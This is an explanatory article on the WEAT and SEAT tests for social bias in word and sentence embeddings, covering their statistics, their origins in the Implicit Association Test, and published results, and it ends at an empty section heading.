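# WEAT and SEAT association tests for bias in embeddings: what small scores do and do not establish

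## Word vectors, the Implicit Association Test and the meanings of bias

The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) and the Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT) are methods for measuring social bias in embeddings, the lists of numbers (vectors) that represent words and sentences inside a language model. The WEAT score measures how much closer one group of words, such as European American first names, is to pleasant words than another group, such as African American first names. *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016) introduced WEAT and was published in *Science* in 2017. SEAT followed in 2019 and applies the same calculation to whole sentences.

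Researchers use WEAT and SEAT to compare models and to check whether an attempt to remove bias has worked. To judge whether a score near zero is good news in either case, readers need to know something about how the vectors are made, the Implicit Association Test that WEAT imitates, and the different things researchers mean by "bias".

### Learning vectors from the company words keep

Linguists in the 1950s noticed that words with similar meanings tend to appear in similar contexts, which is now called the distributional hypothesis. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025), a standard textbook, illustrates it with the word "ongchoi". Someone who doesn't know the word might read that ongchoi is delicious with garlic and good over rice. If they have seen spinach and chard in similar sentences, they will guess that ongchoi is a leafy green.

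A computer can make the same guess by counting. Take every occurrence of "cherry" in Wikipedia and count which words stand within a few places of it: "pie" appears 442 times, "data" 8 times and "computer" twice. For "information" the same three counts are 5, 3,982 and 3,325. Each row of counts is a vector, and the usual measure of how related two words are is the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

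cos(v, w) = (v · w) / (|v| |w|)

The top of the fraction is the dot product, which is found by multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding the results. For "cherry" and "information" that gives 442 × 5 + 8 × 3,982 + 2 × 3,325 = 40,716. The bottom is the product of the two lengths, each of which is the square root of the sum of the squared numbers, here about 442.1 and 5,187.7. The cosine similarity is 0.018. For "digital", with counts of 5, 1,683 and 1,670, the cosine with "information" is 0.996. Frequent words have longer vectors, so without dividing by the lengths they would look similar to almost everything.

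Two vectors have a cosine of 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Vectors of raw counts have no negative entries, so their cosines stay between 0 and 1. The vectors WEAT uses can have negative entries, so their cosines can fall below zero.

Those vectors also have only between 50 and 1,000 numbers each, whereas a row in a table of counts has one for every word in the vocabulary. An algorithm learns them by predicting which words appear near each other. In word2vec, the software that made such vectors popular in 2013, every word starts with a random vector. The algorithm then moves through the text one word at a time. At "tablespoon of apricot jam" it pairs "apricot" with its real neighbours, such as "jam", and with a few words drawn at random, such as "aardvark". It computes the probability that a word c is a real neighbour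 of a word w as 1 / (1 + e^(−c·w)), which rises with the dot product of their vectors. Then it adjusts the numbers slightly to raise the dot product of "apricot" and "jam" and lower that of "apricot" and "aardvark". After many millions of these steps, only the vectors are kept.

The random words are essential because without them, as Goldberg and Levy (2014) point out in *word2vec Explained*, the algorithm could reach a perfect result by giving every word the same vector. They write that they "don't really know" why the procedure gives similar words similar vectors. Their intuition is that words that share many neighbours should end up alike, but they call this "very hand-wavy". The same two researchers later supported it more rigorously by showing that word2vec in effect compresses a weighted table of co-occurrence counts.

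Two words can have a high cosine because they have similar neighbours, even if they rarely appear together. "Wrote" and "said" are related in this way, whereas "wrote" and "book" are related because they appear together. So a first name can lie close to pleasant words without appearing next to them in the text. The distances also depend on how many neighbouring words the algorithm takes in. Jurafsky and Martin report that with a window of two words on each side, the nearest words to "Hogwarts" were other fictional schools, and with five words on each side they were "Dumbledore" and "Malfoy". Even two training runs on the same text can give different vectors, because the starting values and the noise words are random. An association score therefore describes a particular set of vectors directly and the language of the text only indirectly.

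For WEAT, Caliskan and colleagues mainly used GloVe, another widely used method, which works from ratios of co-occurrence probabilities over the whole text. They downloaded pretrained vectors, with 300 numbers for each of 2.2 million distinct words, built from a web crawl of 840 billion words. They chose these because training their own would have involved more choices, and because they wanted to test the vectors that real applications might use.

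Word2vec and GloVe produce static embeddings, in which each word has one fixed vector. "Mouse" has the same vector whether it means the rodent or the computer device. First names that are also ordinary words, such as "Will", were therefore a problem, and in one experiment Caliskan and colleagues discarded the fifth of the names whose vectors were least like those of other names. Newer models such as BERT and GPT-2 produce contextual embeddings, which change with the surrounding sentence, so "mouse" has a different vector in a sentence with "cheese" than in one with "keyboard". Because these models have no single vector for a word, applying WEAT to them requires choosing a sentence to put the word in, and SEAT was one way to do that.

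### The Implicit Association Test

WEAT is modeled on a test for people, the Implicit Association Test (IAT). Greenwald, McGhee and Schwartz (1998) introduced the IAT in *Measuring Individual Differences in Implicit Cognition* with a thought experiment. You first say "hello" to every male face or male name you see and "goodbye" to every female one, which is easy. You then keep the rule for faces but reverse it for names, so that a female name gets "hello". Most people would slow down considerably, and the amount of slowing measures how strongly they associate the names with the faces.

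The real test uses two keys on a computer keyboard. In the first experiment, 32 psychology students sorted the names of flowers and insects, along with pleasant and unpleasant words, 25 of each kind. They first sorted flowers from insects, using one key for each, and then pleasant words from unpleasant ones. Next, the two tasks alternated on the same two keys. For half the students, flowers shared a key with pleasant words. These students then practised with the flower and insect keys swapped and repeated the combined task, with insects now sharing the key for pleasant words. The other half did the two pairings in the opposite order. On average, students answered about 167 milliseconds faster when flowers and pleasant words shared a key. The effect size was 1.35, meaning that the average difference, computed on the logarithms of the times, was 1.35 times its standard deviation across the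 students. In a later experiment, White students, including those who described themselves as unprejudiced, found it easier to pair pleasant words with White names than with Black names.

Greenwald, McGhee and Schwartz describe the IAT score as a measure of the "differential association" of two concepts with an attribute. The score is therefore relative, and it cannot separate a liking for flowers from a dislike of insects. *Best research practices for using the Implicit Association Test* (Greenwald, Brendl and colleagues, 2021) uses "implicit" to mean only that the measurement is indirect, since nobody asks the subjects what they think, so the word need not mean unconscious.

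Psychologists have also disagreed about what a score of zero means. The 1998 paper treated a zero on the race test as no preference. Critics replied in 2015 that the true neutral point is about half a standard deviation higher, so the test overstates how many people prefer White to Black. Greenwald and colleagues answer with a meta-analysis of 36 studies and 9,808 people. If zero is the neutral point, a certain regression line across those studies should pass through the origin, and it did almost exactly.

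That supports the zero point as a feature of the scale, but one person's score of zero is imprecise. The correlation between a first test and a repeat averages only about 0.50. In *The individual-level precision of implicit measures*, Cummins and Hussey (2025) estimated the uncertainty of single scores by resampling each person's key presses. On the race test, a score of 0 had a 95% interval from −0.38 to 0.38. Project Implicit, the website where most people encounter the IAT, set its threshold for "moderate" bias at 0.35, so someone who scores zero may have no preference or a moderate one in either direction.

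### What carries over to WEAT

Caliskan and colleagues kept the IAT's four-set design but used cosine similarity instead of reaction time. Two sets of target words stand for the concepts being compared, and two sets of attribute words stand for what people may associate with them. They also reused the psychologists' word lists. In the test for gender and careers, the targets are male names such as John, Paul and Mike and female names such as Amy, Joan and Lisa. The attributes are career words such as "salary" and "office" and family words such as "home" and "wedding".

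Caliskan et al. write that "the 'subjects' in our experiments are words, not people", and they warn that WEAT's p-values and effect sizes do not have the same interpretation as those of the IAT. For example, when 28,108 people took an online IAT on gender and the arts, they associated female terms with the arts more than with mathematics, with an effect size of 0.82. WEAT gave 1.06 for the same association. This does not show that the vectors are more biased than the people, because the human effect size is in units of the variation among thousands of people, while the WEAT effect size is in units of the variation among sixteen words, eight for mathematics and eight for the arts. The p-values also differ in meaning. A low p-value in the IAT bears on whether the result would hold for people outside the sample, while in WEAT it bears on how the sixteen words happen to divide into two groups.

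WEAT avoids some of the IAT's weaknesses because it has no human subjects to get tired or press the wrong key. Repeating it on the same vectors gives the same effect size, so the wide intervals that Cummins and Hussey found do not apply to WEAT. Its uncertainty comes from the training run and, above all, from the choice of words. The psychologists picked words that their subjects would know and could sort without hesitation. That rule suits a timed test, but it does not ensure that eight such words are a fair sample of how a set of vectors represents women or mathematics.

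### Three things called bias

In its widest sense, bias is any statistical regularity that a model picks up from text. Narayanan, who announced the WEAT draft in *Language necessarily contains human biases* on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, used the word in a "morally neutral sense". This sense covers the association of flowers with pleasantness, as well as associations that reflect facts. In the GloVe vectors, for example, the strength of an occupation's association with female words correlated at 0.90 with the percentage of women among US workers in that occupation. Caliskan and colleagues remark that such associations would be harmful in judging job applicants but useful to a historian working out from old advertisements who did which job. They reserve the word "prejudice" for unacceptable bias.

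They even wrote that "bias is meaning". The computer scientist Hal Daumé III objected in the comments under Narayanan's post that "doctor" may correlate with "male", but maleness is not part of what the word means. Bryson conceded that the slogan might go too far, and explained that the authors take a word's meaning to be the set of expectations people have about its use. On either view of meaning, vectors with no bias in this widest sense would be useless, because they would contain no information from the text.

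A narrower sense of bias covers only harmful stereotypes in the vectors, such as a closer association between African American names and unpleasant words. In *Language (Technology) is Power*, Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020) say a system causes representational harm when it represents some social groups less favourably than others, demeans them or fails to recognise that they exist. Cosine similarity cannot be used to determine which regularities count as harmful stereotypes. Caliskan and colleagues found that their vectors reproduce the greater stigma attached to mental illness than to physical illness, and asked who should decide whether that is a prejudice that needs correcting.

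Bias can also mean unequal treatment by a working system. *Situated Data, Situated Systems* (2020) quotes a 1996 definition of biased computer systems as those that "systematically and unfairly discriminate" against some people in favour of others. For example, a program that ranks job applicants may place women lower, or a filter for offensive language may flag harmless posts in African American English. Finding this kind of bias requires examining how the system treats people or their words.

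Researchers have often shifted between senses of "bias". Blodgett and colleagues surveyed 146 papers on bias in language technology and found "racial bias" used for WEAT's result on names, for sentiment programs that score sentences differently depending on the name in them, and for filters that rate tweets in African American English as more offensive. Thirty of the papers gave the unfair distribution of resources such as jobs and credit as a reason for the work, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it. Researchers studying embeddings were especially likely to justify their work by citing effects on later applications, typically résumé screening, that they had imagined but not measured.

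Stereotypes in word vectors can lead to unequal treatment. Caliskan and colleagues describe a deliberately crude sentiment program that adds up how positive or negative each word's vector is. Replacing a European American name in a film review with an African American one, whose vector is less positive, lowers the review's score. Most systems do far more computation between the vectors and the output. Caliskan and colleagues also argue that a system could keep its associations but have a separate component that stops it from acting on them, much as people can override their reflexes. Unequal treatment can also occur without showing up in a test based on first names, because a filter may penalise a dialect for its spellings and turns of phrase.

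WEAT and SEAT test vectors for stereotypes. Suppose one of them gives an effect size that is near zero or not statistically significant. How much can we conclude from that about whether the vectors contain a harmful stereotype, and can we conclude anything about how a system built on them will treat people?

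## How WEAT turns four word lists into a score

WEAT needs only a set of vectors and four lists of words. It produces an effect size and a p-value, and the arithmetic for a few words is simple enough to do on paper.

### From word lists to a test statistic

WEAT takes two lists of target words, X and Y, which must be equally long, and two lists of attribute words, A and B. In the first test that Caliskan and colleagues ran, X holds 25 flower names, Y holds 25 insect names, A holds 25 pleasant words such as "love" and "peace", and B holds 25 unpleasant words such as "poison" and "filth". They ordered the lists so that a positive score always means the association they expected, here between flowers and pleasantness. Swapping X and Y, or A and B, flips the sign.

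Every target word w then gets a word association, which is its mean cosine similarity to A minus its mean cosine similarity to B:

s(w, A, B) = mean of cos(w, a) over all a in A − mean of cos(w, b) over all b in B

A positive value means that the word lies nearer to the pleasant words than to the unpleasant ones. Schröder, Schulz and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Properties of Cosine Based Bias Scores for Word Embeddings*, rewrite this formula in a way that makes the geometry easier to see. Scale every attribute vector to length 1, then average those in A to get a single vector â and those in B to get b̂. The word association becomes

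s(w, A, B) = cos(w, â − b̂) × |â − b̂|

The 50 attribute words therefore define one direction in the space, from unpleasant to pleasant, and s measures how far w points along it. Differences between flowers and insects in any other direction don't affect the score. The value of s cannot exceed |â − b̂|, a length that depends on the attribute words and the model, so a word association of 0.1 may be large in one set of vectors and small in another.

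The test statistic adds up the word associations in X and subtracts those in Y:

s(X, Y, A, B) = sum of s(x, A, B) over all x in X − sum of s(y, A, B) over all y in Y

Here is a small example with two words in each list. The words come from the original lists but the cosines are invented.

| | love | peace | poison | filth | s(w, A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| rose (X) | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.35 − 0.10 = 0.25 |
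| daisy (X) | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.15 − 0.10 = 0.05 |
| moth (Y) | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.10 |
| wasp (Y) | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.05 − 0.25 = −0.20 |

The flowers add up to 0.30 and the insects to −0.10, so the test statistic is 0.40.

### The permutation test

Is 0.40 a lot? WEAT's null hypothesis is that flowers and insects do not differ in how close they are to pleasant and unpleasant words. If that were true, the labels "flower" and "insect" would be arbitrary, and other ways of dividing the same four words into two pairs should often give a statistic just as large. The p-value is the share of regroupings (Xi, Yi) that give a larger one:

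p = Pr[s(Xi, Yi, A, B) > s(X, Y, A, B)]

Four words divide into two labelled pairs in six ways.

| In place of X | In place of Y | Test statistic |
|---|---|---|
| rose, daisy | moth, wasp | 0.40 (the real grouping) |
| rose, moth | daisy, wasp | 0.50 |
| rose, wasp | daisy, moth | −0.10 |
| daisy, moth | rose, wasp | 0.10 |
| daisy, wasp | rose, moth | −0.50 |
| moth, wasp | rose, daisy | −0.40 |

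One of the six regroupings scores higher than the real one, because "moth" is more strongly associated with pleasant words than "daisy" is in these made-up vectors. So p is 1/6, or about 0.17, well above the usual threshold of 0.05.

The test is one-sided. If the insects had been more closely associated with the pleasant words than the flowers were, the statistic would have been negative, most regroupings would have produced a larger one, and p would have been close to 1. A high p-value can therefore mean that there is no association, that there are too few words to detect one, or that the association runs the other way. The sign of the effect size helps identify the last case.

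For the p-value, the 2017 paper's text describes a random permutation of the attribute words, but its formula regroups the target words. A software package for repeating the study, R-universe's *Tools and replication materials for Caliskan, Bryson, and Narayanan (2017)* (2024), follows the formula and keeps the attribute words fixed, so its p-value doesn't account for the researcher's choice of pleasant and unpleasant words. To account for that choice, the package also offers a method that resamples the words in each of the four lists, with repeats allowed, 300 times by default, and gives an interval for the difference in cosines.

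The number of regroupings grows quickly with list length, from 12,870 for eight words in each target list to about 126 trillion for 25. According to the supplementary materials for *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders* (2019), the paper that introduced SEAT, Caliskan et al. dealt with this by drawing 100,000 regroupings at random, fitting a normal curve to the results and reading the p-value off the curve's tail. A sample of 100,000 is too small to measure a chance of one in a hundred million directly, so the smallest published p-values depend on the curve having the right shape far out in the tail.

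The SEAT researchers found that their data did not always follow a normal curve. They went through every regrouping when there were 100,000 or fewer, and otherwise sampled. They also counted ties, so the real grouping is always included and p can never be zero. That rule gives the example above a p-value of 2/6.

### The effect size and its ceiling

The effect size d is the difference between the two groups' mean word associations, divided by the standard deviation over all the target words together:

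d = [mean of s(x, A, B) over X − mean of s(y, A, B) over Y] / standard deviation of s(w, A, B) over X and Y combined

In the example, the mean is 0.15 for the flowers and −0.05 for the insects, a difference of 0.20. Dividing this by 0.162, the standard deviation of 0.25, 0.05, 0.10 and −0.20, gives a d of 1.23. That standard deviation is calculated by dividing by the number of words, n. Caliskan et al. divided by n − 1 instead, which gives a d of 1.07. Either value would count as large by the usual labels, even though "moth" scored higher than "daisy" and p was 0.17.

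However strong the association, d cannot go above 2 or below −2. To see why, let μ be the mean of all the word associations. X and Y are equally long, so their means lie equally far from μ, at μ + δ and μ − δ, and the top of the fraction is 2δ. The variance over all the words has two parts. One is δ², which comes from the gap between the groups, and the other is v, the average variance inside them. Therefore

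d = 2δ / √(δ² + v)

Since v cannot be negative, the denominator is at least |δ|, so the fraction always lies between −2 and 2. The n − 1 version lowers the maximum slightly, to 1.94 for a test with 16 target words and 1.98 for one with 50.

d is exactly 2 only when v is zero, meaning that the words in X all share one association score and the words in Y all share another. Schröder and colleagues, who prove the same bound, add that the two scores must be equal and opposite, but that condition is unnecessary. If every flower scored 0.3 and every insect 0.1, d would still be 2, even though the insects would also be closer to the pleasant words than to the unpleasant ones. Scores of 0.301 and 0.300 would give 2 as well, because d measures the gap between the groups relative to the spread of the scores, not the size of the gap itself.

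The usual labels for effect sizes (0.2 small, 0.5 medium, 0.8 large) come from the statistician Jacob Cohen. Caliskan and colleagues quote them when reporting the IAT results, and *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (Ono, Ross and Saiki, 2026) still describes WEAT's d as analogous to Cohen's. But Cohen's d divides by the spread inside the groups, roughly √v, so it has no upper limit, whereas the WEAT denominator also includes the gap between the groups. The two scales are close for weak associations, where 0.2 on Cohen's scale is 0.20 on WEAT's and 0.8 is 0.74, but they differ greatly for strong ones. A WEAT score of 1.50 with 25 words in each target list corresponds to about 2.3 on Cohen's scale, and 1.81 with eight words in each corresponds to about 4.9.

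Cohen's labels would still be unreliable after converting between the scales. If you shuffle the words at random in a test with eight in each target list, d has a standard deviation of 0.5, so chance alone regularly produces what Cohen would call a medium effect.

The p-value adds almost no information once you know d and m, the number of words in each target list. Regrouping the target words changes the numerator of d but not the denominator, so the regroupings rank in the same order by test statistic as by d. If the results follow a normal curve, p is the area of the curve's tail beyond d × √(m/2). For mathematics and the arts, d is 1.06 and m is 8, so the tail starts at 2.12 and has an area of 0.017. The published p-value is 0.018, and the small difference comes from rounding.

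### The ten original tests

Caliskan and colleagues chose IATs that dealt with attitudes common in society and had published word lists. The table gives their results for the GloVe vectors, with p-values rounded up, and the effect sizes from a second run on word2vec vectors trained on Google News.

| Targets (X / Y) | Attributes (A / B) | Words per target list | Words per attribute list | d, GloVe | p, GloVe | d, word2vec |
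|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers / insects | Pleasant / unpleasant | 25 | 25 | 1.50 | 10⁻⁷ | 1.54 |
| Musical instruments / weapons | Pleasant / unpleasant | 25 | 25 | 1.53 | 10⁻⁷ | 1.63 |
| European American / African American names, from the IAT | Pleasant / unpleasant | 32 | 25 | 1.41 | 10⁻⁸ | 0.58 |
| European American / African American names, from a hiring study | Pleasant / unpleasant | 16 (18 for word2vec) | 25 | 1.50 | 10⁻⁴ | 1.24 |
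| The same names | Pleasant / unpleasant, shorter lists | 16 (18 for word2vec) | 8 | 1.28 | 10⁻³ | 0.72 |
| Male / female names | Career / family | 8 | 8 | 1.81 | 10⁻³ | 1.89 |
| Mathematics / arts | Male / female terms | 8 | 8 | 1.06 | 0.018 | 0.97 |
| Science / arts | Male / female terms | 8 | 8 | 1.24 | 10⁻² | 1.24 |
| Mental / physical disease | Temporary / permanent | 6 | 7 | 1.38 | 10⁻² | 1.30 |
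| Young / old people's names | Pleasant / unpleasant | 8 | 8 | 1.21 | 10⁻² | −0.08 |

The insect and weapon comparisons are positive controls rather than tests for a prejudice that people worry about. They check for associations that everyone agrees exist, to show that the test can detect something. Greenwald et al. used them to validate the IAT, and Caliskan et al. repeated them to validate WEAT.

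In the hiring study, the economists Bertrand and Mullainathan answered 1,300 job advertisements with nearly 5,000 résumés that were identical except for the names. Applicants with European American names were 50% more likely to be offered an interview. The same names differed in pleasantness on WEAT with either set of attribute words. This is consistent with the economists' view that implicit bias helps explain the hiring result, but it can't show what went on in the employers' minds.

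Some African American names were too rare in the web text to have usable vectors. This meant dropping 18 of the 50 names from the list taken from the IAT, along with 18 European American names chosen at random to keep the lists equal in length. The GloVe result therefore covers only the more common African American names.

All ten GloVe results and nine of the ten word2vec results were significant at the 0.05 level. Caliskan et al. describe those nine word2vec effect sizes as large, but two of them, 0.58 and 0.72, are medium by Cohen's labels. Both come from tests on European American and African American names, and both GloVe scores for those tests were above 1.2. The score for the names from the IAT was less than half as high with word2vec as with GloVe, while the score for flowers was nearly the same. The vectors differ in both training text and algorithm, so we cannot tell from this comparison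 whether news articles associate the names with unpleasantness less than the wider web does. The word2vec text was also about a tenth of the size, and Caliskan et al. point out that this makes the vectors for rarer words, "especially names", noisier.

### Checking word associations against employment figures

Even if all ten results hold, differences between cosines might not measure anything outside the vectors. The 2017 paper's best evidence that they do comes from a companion method, the Word Embedding Factual Association Test (WEFAT), which some later researchers call SC-WEAT. WEFAT uses one list of target words and pairs each with a real-world number. For occupations, the number is the percentage of workers who are women, according to 2015 US Bureau of Labor Statistics figures.

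WEFAT gives each word its own normalised association score:

[mean of cos(w, a) over A − mean of cos(w, b) over B] / standard deviation of cos(w, x) over all x in A and B combined

Here A holds eight female terms, such as "woman" and "she", and B holds eight male terms. The denominator is the spread of a single word's cosines with the attribute words, whereas d divides by the spread of word associations across the target words. Finally, a linear regression predicts the real-world number from the score.

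Because the vectors represent single words, Caliskan et al. shortened job titles, turning "chemical engineer" into "engineer", and dropped those they couldn't shorten. That left 50 occupations, including "technician" and "scientist". The scores for these occupations produced the correlation of 0.90 mentioned earlier, with a p-value below 10⁻¹⁸. A straight line fitted to the scores accounts for about 81% of the variation in the percentages of women. Caliskan et al. did the same with 50 first names that both sexes use, such as Kelly and Jesse, and compared the scores with the 1990 census. The correlation was 0.84, which they suggest may be lower because of the age of the census data.

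The occupations' gender scores were also similar in GloVe and word2vec, with a correlation of 0.88. In their 2016 draft, Caliskan and colleagues also check the scores against Google Translate. They translated sentences about the same 50 occupations into English from languages whose pronouns have no gender. The translations used "he" for most of the occupations and "she" for about a quarter, and the gender association of the word vectors "almost perfectly" predicted which pronoun appeared.

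Other researchers found weaker links with employment. *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data* (2018) compared 62 occupations with official figures for the United Kingdom and found a correlation of 0.57. *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes* (2017) used the Google News vectors and a different measure of distance. In a regression on 66 data points, distance explained 46% of the variation in women's share of occupations (on a logarithmic scale), equivalent to a correlation of about 0.68. The studies used different occupations, vectors and formulas, but together they suggest that the link between vectors and employment is real and that 0.90 is at the high end.

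WEFAT is good evidence that differences in cosine can carry real information about gender. It is weaker evidence for WEAT scores in general, because it tests the scores of single words rather than d, which summarises two groups. It also covers only gender, where scores can be checked against official statistics. There are no such statistics for how pleasant people find a name. WEFAT also does not establish that zero is the neutral point, because adding the same amount to every occupation's score would leave the correlation at 0.90 but would move some occupations from the male side of zero to the female side.

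### From finding associations to rating models

Bryson (2017), in *faq for our semantics paper*, writes that the purpose of the work was to ask whether people can pass on implicit associations, including prejudices, through the way they use words. WEAT was a way of "checking how sure we are" that two sets of words go together. A positive result matters most for that purpose, because if vectors learned only from text reproduce an association that psychologists have already found in people, the association must be recoverable from text. It doesn't much matter whether d is 1.2 or 1.5, and no conclusion depends on a score of zero.

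Caliskan and colleagues also proposed other uses, mostly exploratory. Psychologists could try out a suspected association on text before recruiting subjects, or study historical populations who can no longer take a test. Caliskan and colleagues did expect WEAT to be used for some comparisons between texts written by different demographic groups, and in their 2016 draft they suggested using it to find less prejudiced training text. But they were skeptical of debiasing, which means altering vectors or training data to weaken associations with a social group. In the draft, they called it "fairness through blindness" and argued that it damages a system's picture of the world. Caliskan later made a similar case in Brookings' *Detecting and mitigating bias in natural language processing*, warning that removing gender associations would make vectors less accurate about who does which job.

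Other researchers soon put more weight on the size of the score. The 2019 SEAT paper says that, among significant results, "a larger effect size reflects a more severe bias". *BhashaKritika* (2025), a project to generate training text for Indian languages, used WEAT to rate its synthetic data for gender, caste, religious and regional bias. Its printed formula divides the sum of word associations by the standard deviation, whereas the original divides the difference in means. Values from the printed formula therefore grow with the number of target words, and an eight-word test could reach 16 instead of 2.

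*RobustDebias* (2026) and *A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models* (2026) both treat SEAT values closer to zero as lower bias. The second paper reports that its method cut BERT's effect size from 0.621 to 0.183 for gender and from 0.716 to 0.237 for race, and concludes that the method "effectively reduces social bias".

That conclusion requires much more of the score than the 2017 study did. Effect sizes from two different sets of vectors have to be comparable, and a value near zero has to mean that the association is gone, not that the test missed it. A permutation test cannot show that the association is gone, because failing to reject the null hypothesis does not prove it. Schröder and colleagues likewise say that WEAT can confirm that a stereotype exists in a model but "cannot prove the opposite".

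Caliskan et al. reported a score near zero, −0.08 with a p-value of 0.57, for young and old people's names in the word2vec vectors trained on Google News. They pointed out that the test had few target words and that those words were relatively rare in the text, and they did not conclude that Google News was free of age bias.

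## How SEAT extends the test to sentences, and what it found

*On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders*, by Chandler May, Alex Wang and three colleagues, adapts WEAT to contextual models such as BERT by comparing vectors for whole sentences.

### From a word to a sentence vector

SEAT puts each word from WEAT's lists into several templates, which are sentence frames with little meaning of their own. For example, "Adam" becomes "This is Adam.", "The person's name is Adam." and six other sentences. Most of the templates rely on words like "this" and "here", which point to something without describing it. May and colleagues wanted to measure what a model associates with the name itself, rather than with the settings in which the name appeared in the training text.

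The number of SEAT sentences for a word depends on its grammar. A noun with a plural, such as "caress", gets 14, and an adjective such as "soft" gets three. SEAT treats every sentence as a separate item, so a list of 32 names becomes 256 sentences. If a list mixes nouns and adjectives, the nouns carry more weight in the average.

An encoder, a model that turns text into vectors, then processes each sentence. Most encoders return a vector for every token (a word or part of a word), and a step called pooling reduces these to one vector per sentence. May and colleagues tested seven encoders, using for each the pooling method that its developers recommended or its users commonly chose.

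| Encoder | How it works | Pooling | Numbers per vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe average | Static word vectors with no further processing | Mean of all words | 300 |
| InferSent | Recurrent network trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another | Maximum at each position | 4,096 |
| GenSen | Recurrent networks trained on several tasks, including translation | Last token | 4,096 |
| Universal Sentence Encoder | Averages vectors for words and word pairs, then passes them through a network | None needed | 512 |
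| ELMo | Two language models, one reading forwards and one backwards | Mean of all words | 1,024 |
| GPT | Language model reading left to right | Last token | 768 |
| BERT (large) | Language model trained to fill in missing words | A marker at the start of the sentence | 1,024 |

SEAT uses sentence vectors in place of word vectors in the WEAT formulas, which still give an effect size and a p-value. WEAT is the special case of SEAT in which every sentence is one word long.

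Pooling affects how much of the name reaches the final vector. In the GloVe average for "This is Adam", the name supplies only a third. GPT uses the vector of the last word, which is the name in "This is Adam". In "Adam is here", the last word is "here", and its vector contains only as much about Adam as GPT has carried forward. BERT uses the vector of a marker that isn't a word.

Templates can also lower d without weakening the association. If every flower has a word association of 0.3 and every insect 0.1, d is 2, its maximum. Suppose each word is then placed in two templates, one that raises every score by 0.2 and one that lowers it by 0.2. The group averages stay the same, but the scores within each group now have a variance of 0.04, so d falls to 0.2 / √(0.01 + 0.04), or 0.89. This may partly explain why GloVe scores 1.41 on names and pleasantness with single words but only 0.52 with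 sentences, even though the vectors for the names are identical.

### The angry Black woman and the double bind

May and colleagues ran the ten original tests and added tests for two stereotypes about women. One stereotype portrays Black women as loud, angry and domineering. It contradicts common stereotypes of women in general, so separate tests for gender and race could miss it. The test for it compares 15 first names typical of white women, such as Molly and Emma, with 15 typical of Black women, such as Keisha and Imani. The attributes are 18 adjectives that writers on the stereotype have discussed, such as "shrill" and "argumentative", and 18 rough opposites that May chose using an online thesaurus.

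The other addition comes from a 2004 experiment by the psychologist Madeline Heilman and colleagues on women in typically male jobs. Participants rated clearly successful women as less likable than equally successful men. When it was unclear how well the women had done, participants rated them as less competent than the men. Either judgement can hold back a career, so women face a double bind.

SEAT splits this into two tests. For competence, it compares "John is an engineer." and "Amy is an engineer." with sentences that call the engineer competent or incompetent. For likability, the engineer has "superior technical skills" and the attributes are words such as "agreeable" and "abrasive". These templates deliberately carry meaning, so as a control, May and colleagues also ran the same names and adjectives in the plain templates and as single words to see whether any association depended on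 the job.

### What the seven encoders scored

The table gives effect sizes for four of the encoders. A dagger (†) marks results with p below 0.01. A double dagger (‡) marks those that stayed significant after a correction for the number of tests. The correction requires lower p-values because, with so many tests, some would look significant by chance.

| Test | Input | GloVe average | ELMo | GPT | BERT |
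|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers / insects, pleasantness | Words | 1.50‡ | −0.03 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| | Sentences | 1.56‡ | 0.42‡ | 0.81‡ | 0.62‡ |
| European / African American names, pleasantness | Words | 1.41‡ | −0.40 | 0.60† | −0.11 |
| | Sentences | 0.52‡ | −0.38 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| Male / female names, career and family | Words | 1.81† | −0.45 | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| | Sentences | 1.74‡ | −0.38 | 0.35 | 0.08 |
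| Angry Black woman | Words | 1.10† | 0.53 | 0.08 | −0.32 |
| | Sentences | 0.62‡ | 0.52† | −0.07 | −0.17 |
| Double bind, competence | Words | 1.62† | −0.35 | −0.28 | −0.81 |
| | Sentences | 0.79‡ | −0.15 | 0.10 | 0.39 |
| | Engineer sentences | 0.84 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.17† |
| Double bind, likability | Words | 1.29† | −0.60 | 0.91 | −0.55 |
| | Sentences | 0.69† | −0.45 | −0.20 | −0.35 |
| | Engineer sentences | 0.51 | −0.90 | −0.87 | 0.99 |

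On the tests linking names to pleasantness and gender to career, BERT's scores range from −0.11 to 0.21, and none is significant. GloVe's scores range from 0.52 to 1.81, and all are significant. InferSent and GenSen score much like GloVe on these tests, between 0.97 and 1.84. Taken at face value, the scores suggest that the newer models had lost most of the stereotypes.

The flower test is a positive control, which checks whether the method can detect an undisputed association. With single words, BERT scored 0.22 on flowers and insects, which was not significant. A test that can't detect that flowers are more pleasant than insects can't be trusted to detect a racial stereotype, so BERT's −0.11 for single names is almost worthless as evidence. With sentences, the control works, with a score of 0.62, so the score of 0.05 for names is more informative. But 0.62 is well under half of GloVe's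 1.56, which suggests that SEAT picks up much less in BERT than in GloVe.

The scores in the ELMo column are unreliable because of a programming error, which Husse and Spitz (2022) identified in *Mind Your Bias*. They explain in the appendix that ELMo's software expects a list of words, but the SEAT code passed it each sentence as a single string, so ELMo processed one letter at a time. Fixing the error changed ELMo's score on gender and career from −0.38 to 1.38.

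For the double bind, only the plain-sentence version of the competence test gave results that stayed significant after the correction, including GloVe's 0.79. May and colleagues conclude that these encoders associate women with incompetence whatever the context. None of the engineer sentence tests stayed significant, but they had very little chance to, because each has eight names per list and one template, so its p-value cannot be lower than 1 in 12,870. Even GenSen's 1.84 on gender and careers with eight single names, close to the maximum of 1.94, was not significant after the correction. BERT's two highest scores in the table, 1.17 and 0.99, are both for engineer sentences and were not significant either, while its 0.62 for flowers was, because the flower test has many more sentences. Counting significant results therefore makes BERT look less biased than its effect sizes do.

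### Nearly identical tests with different results

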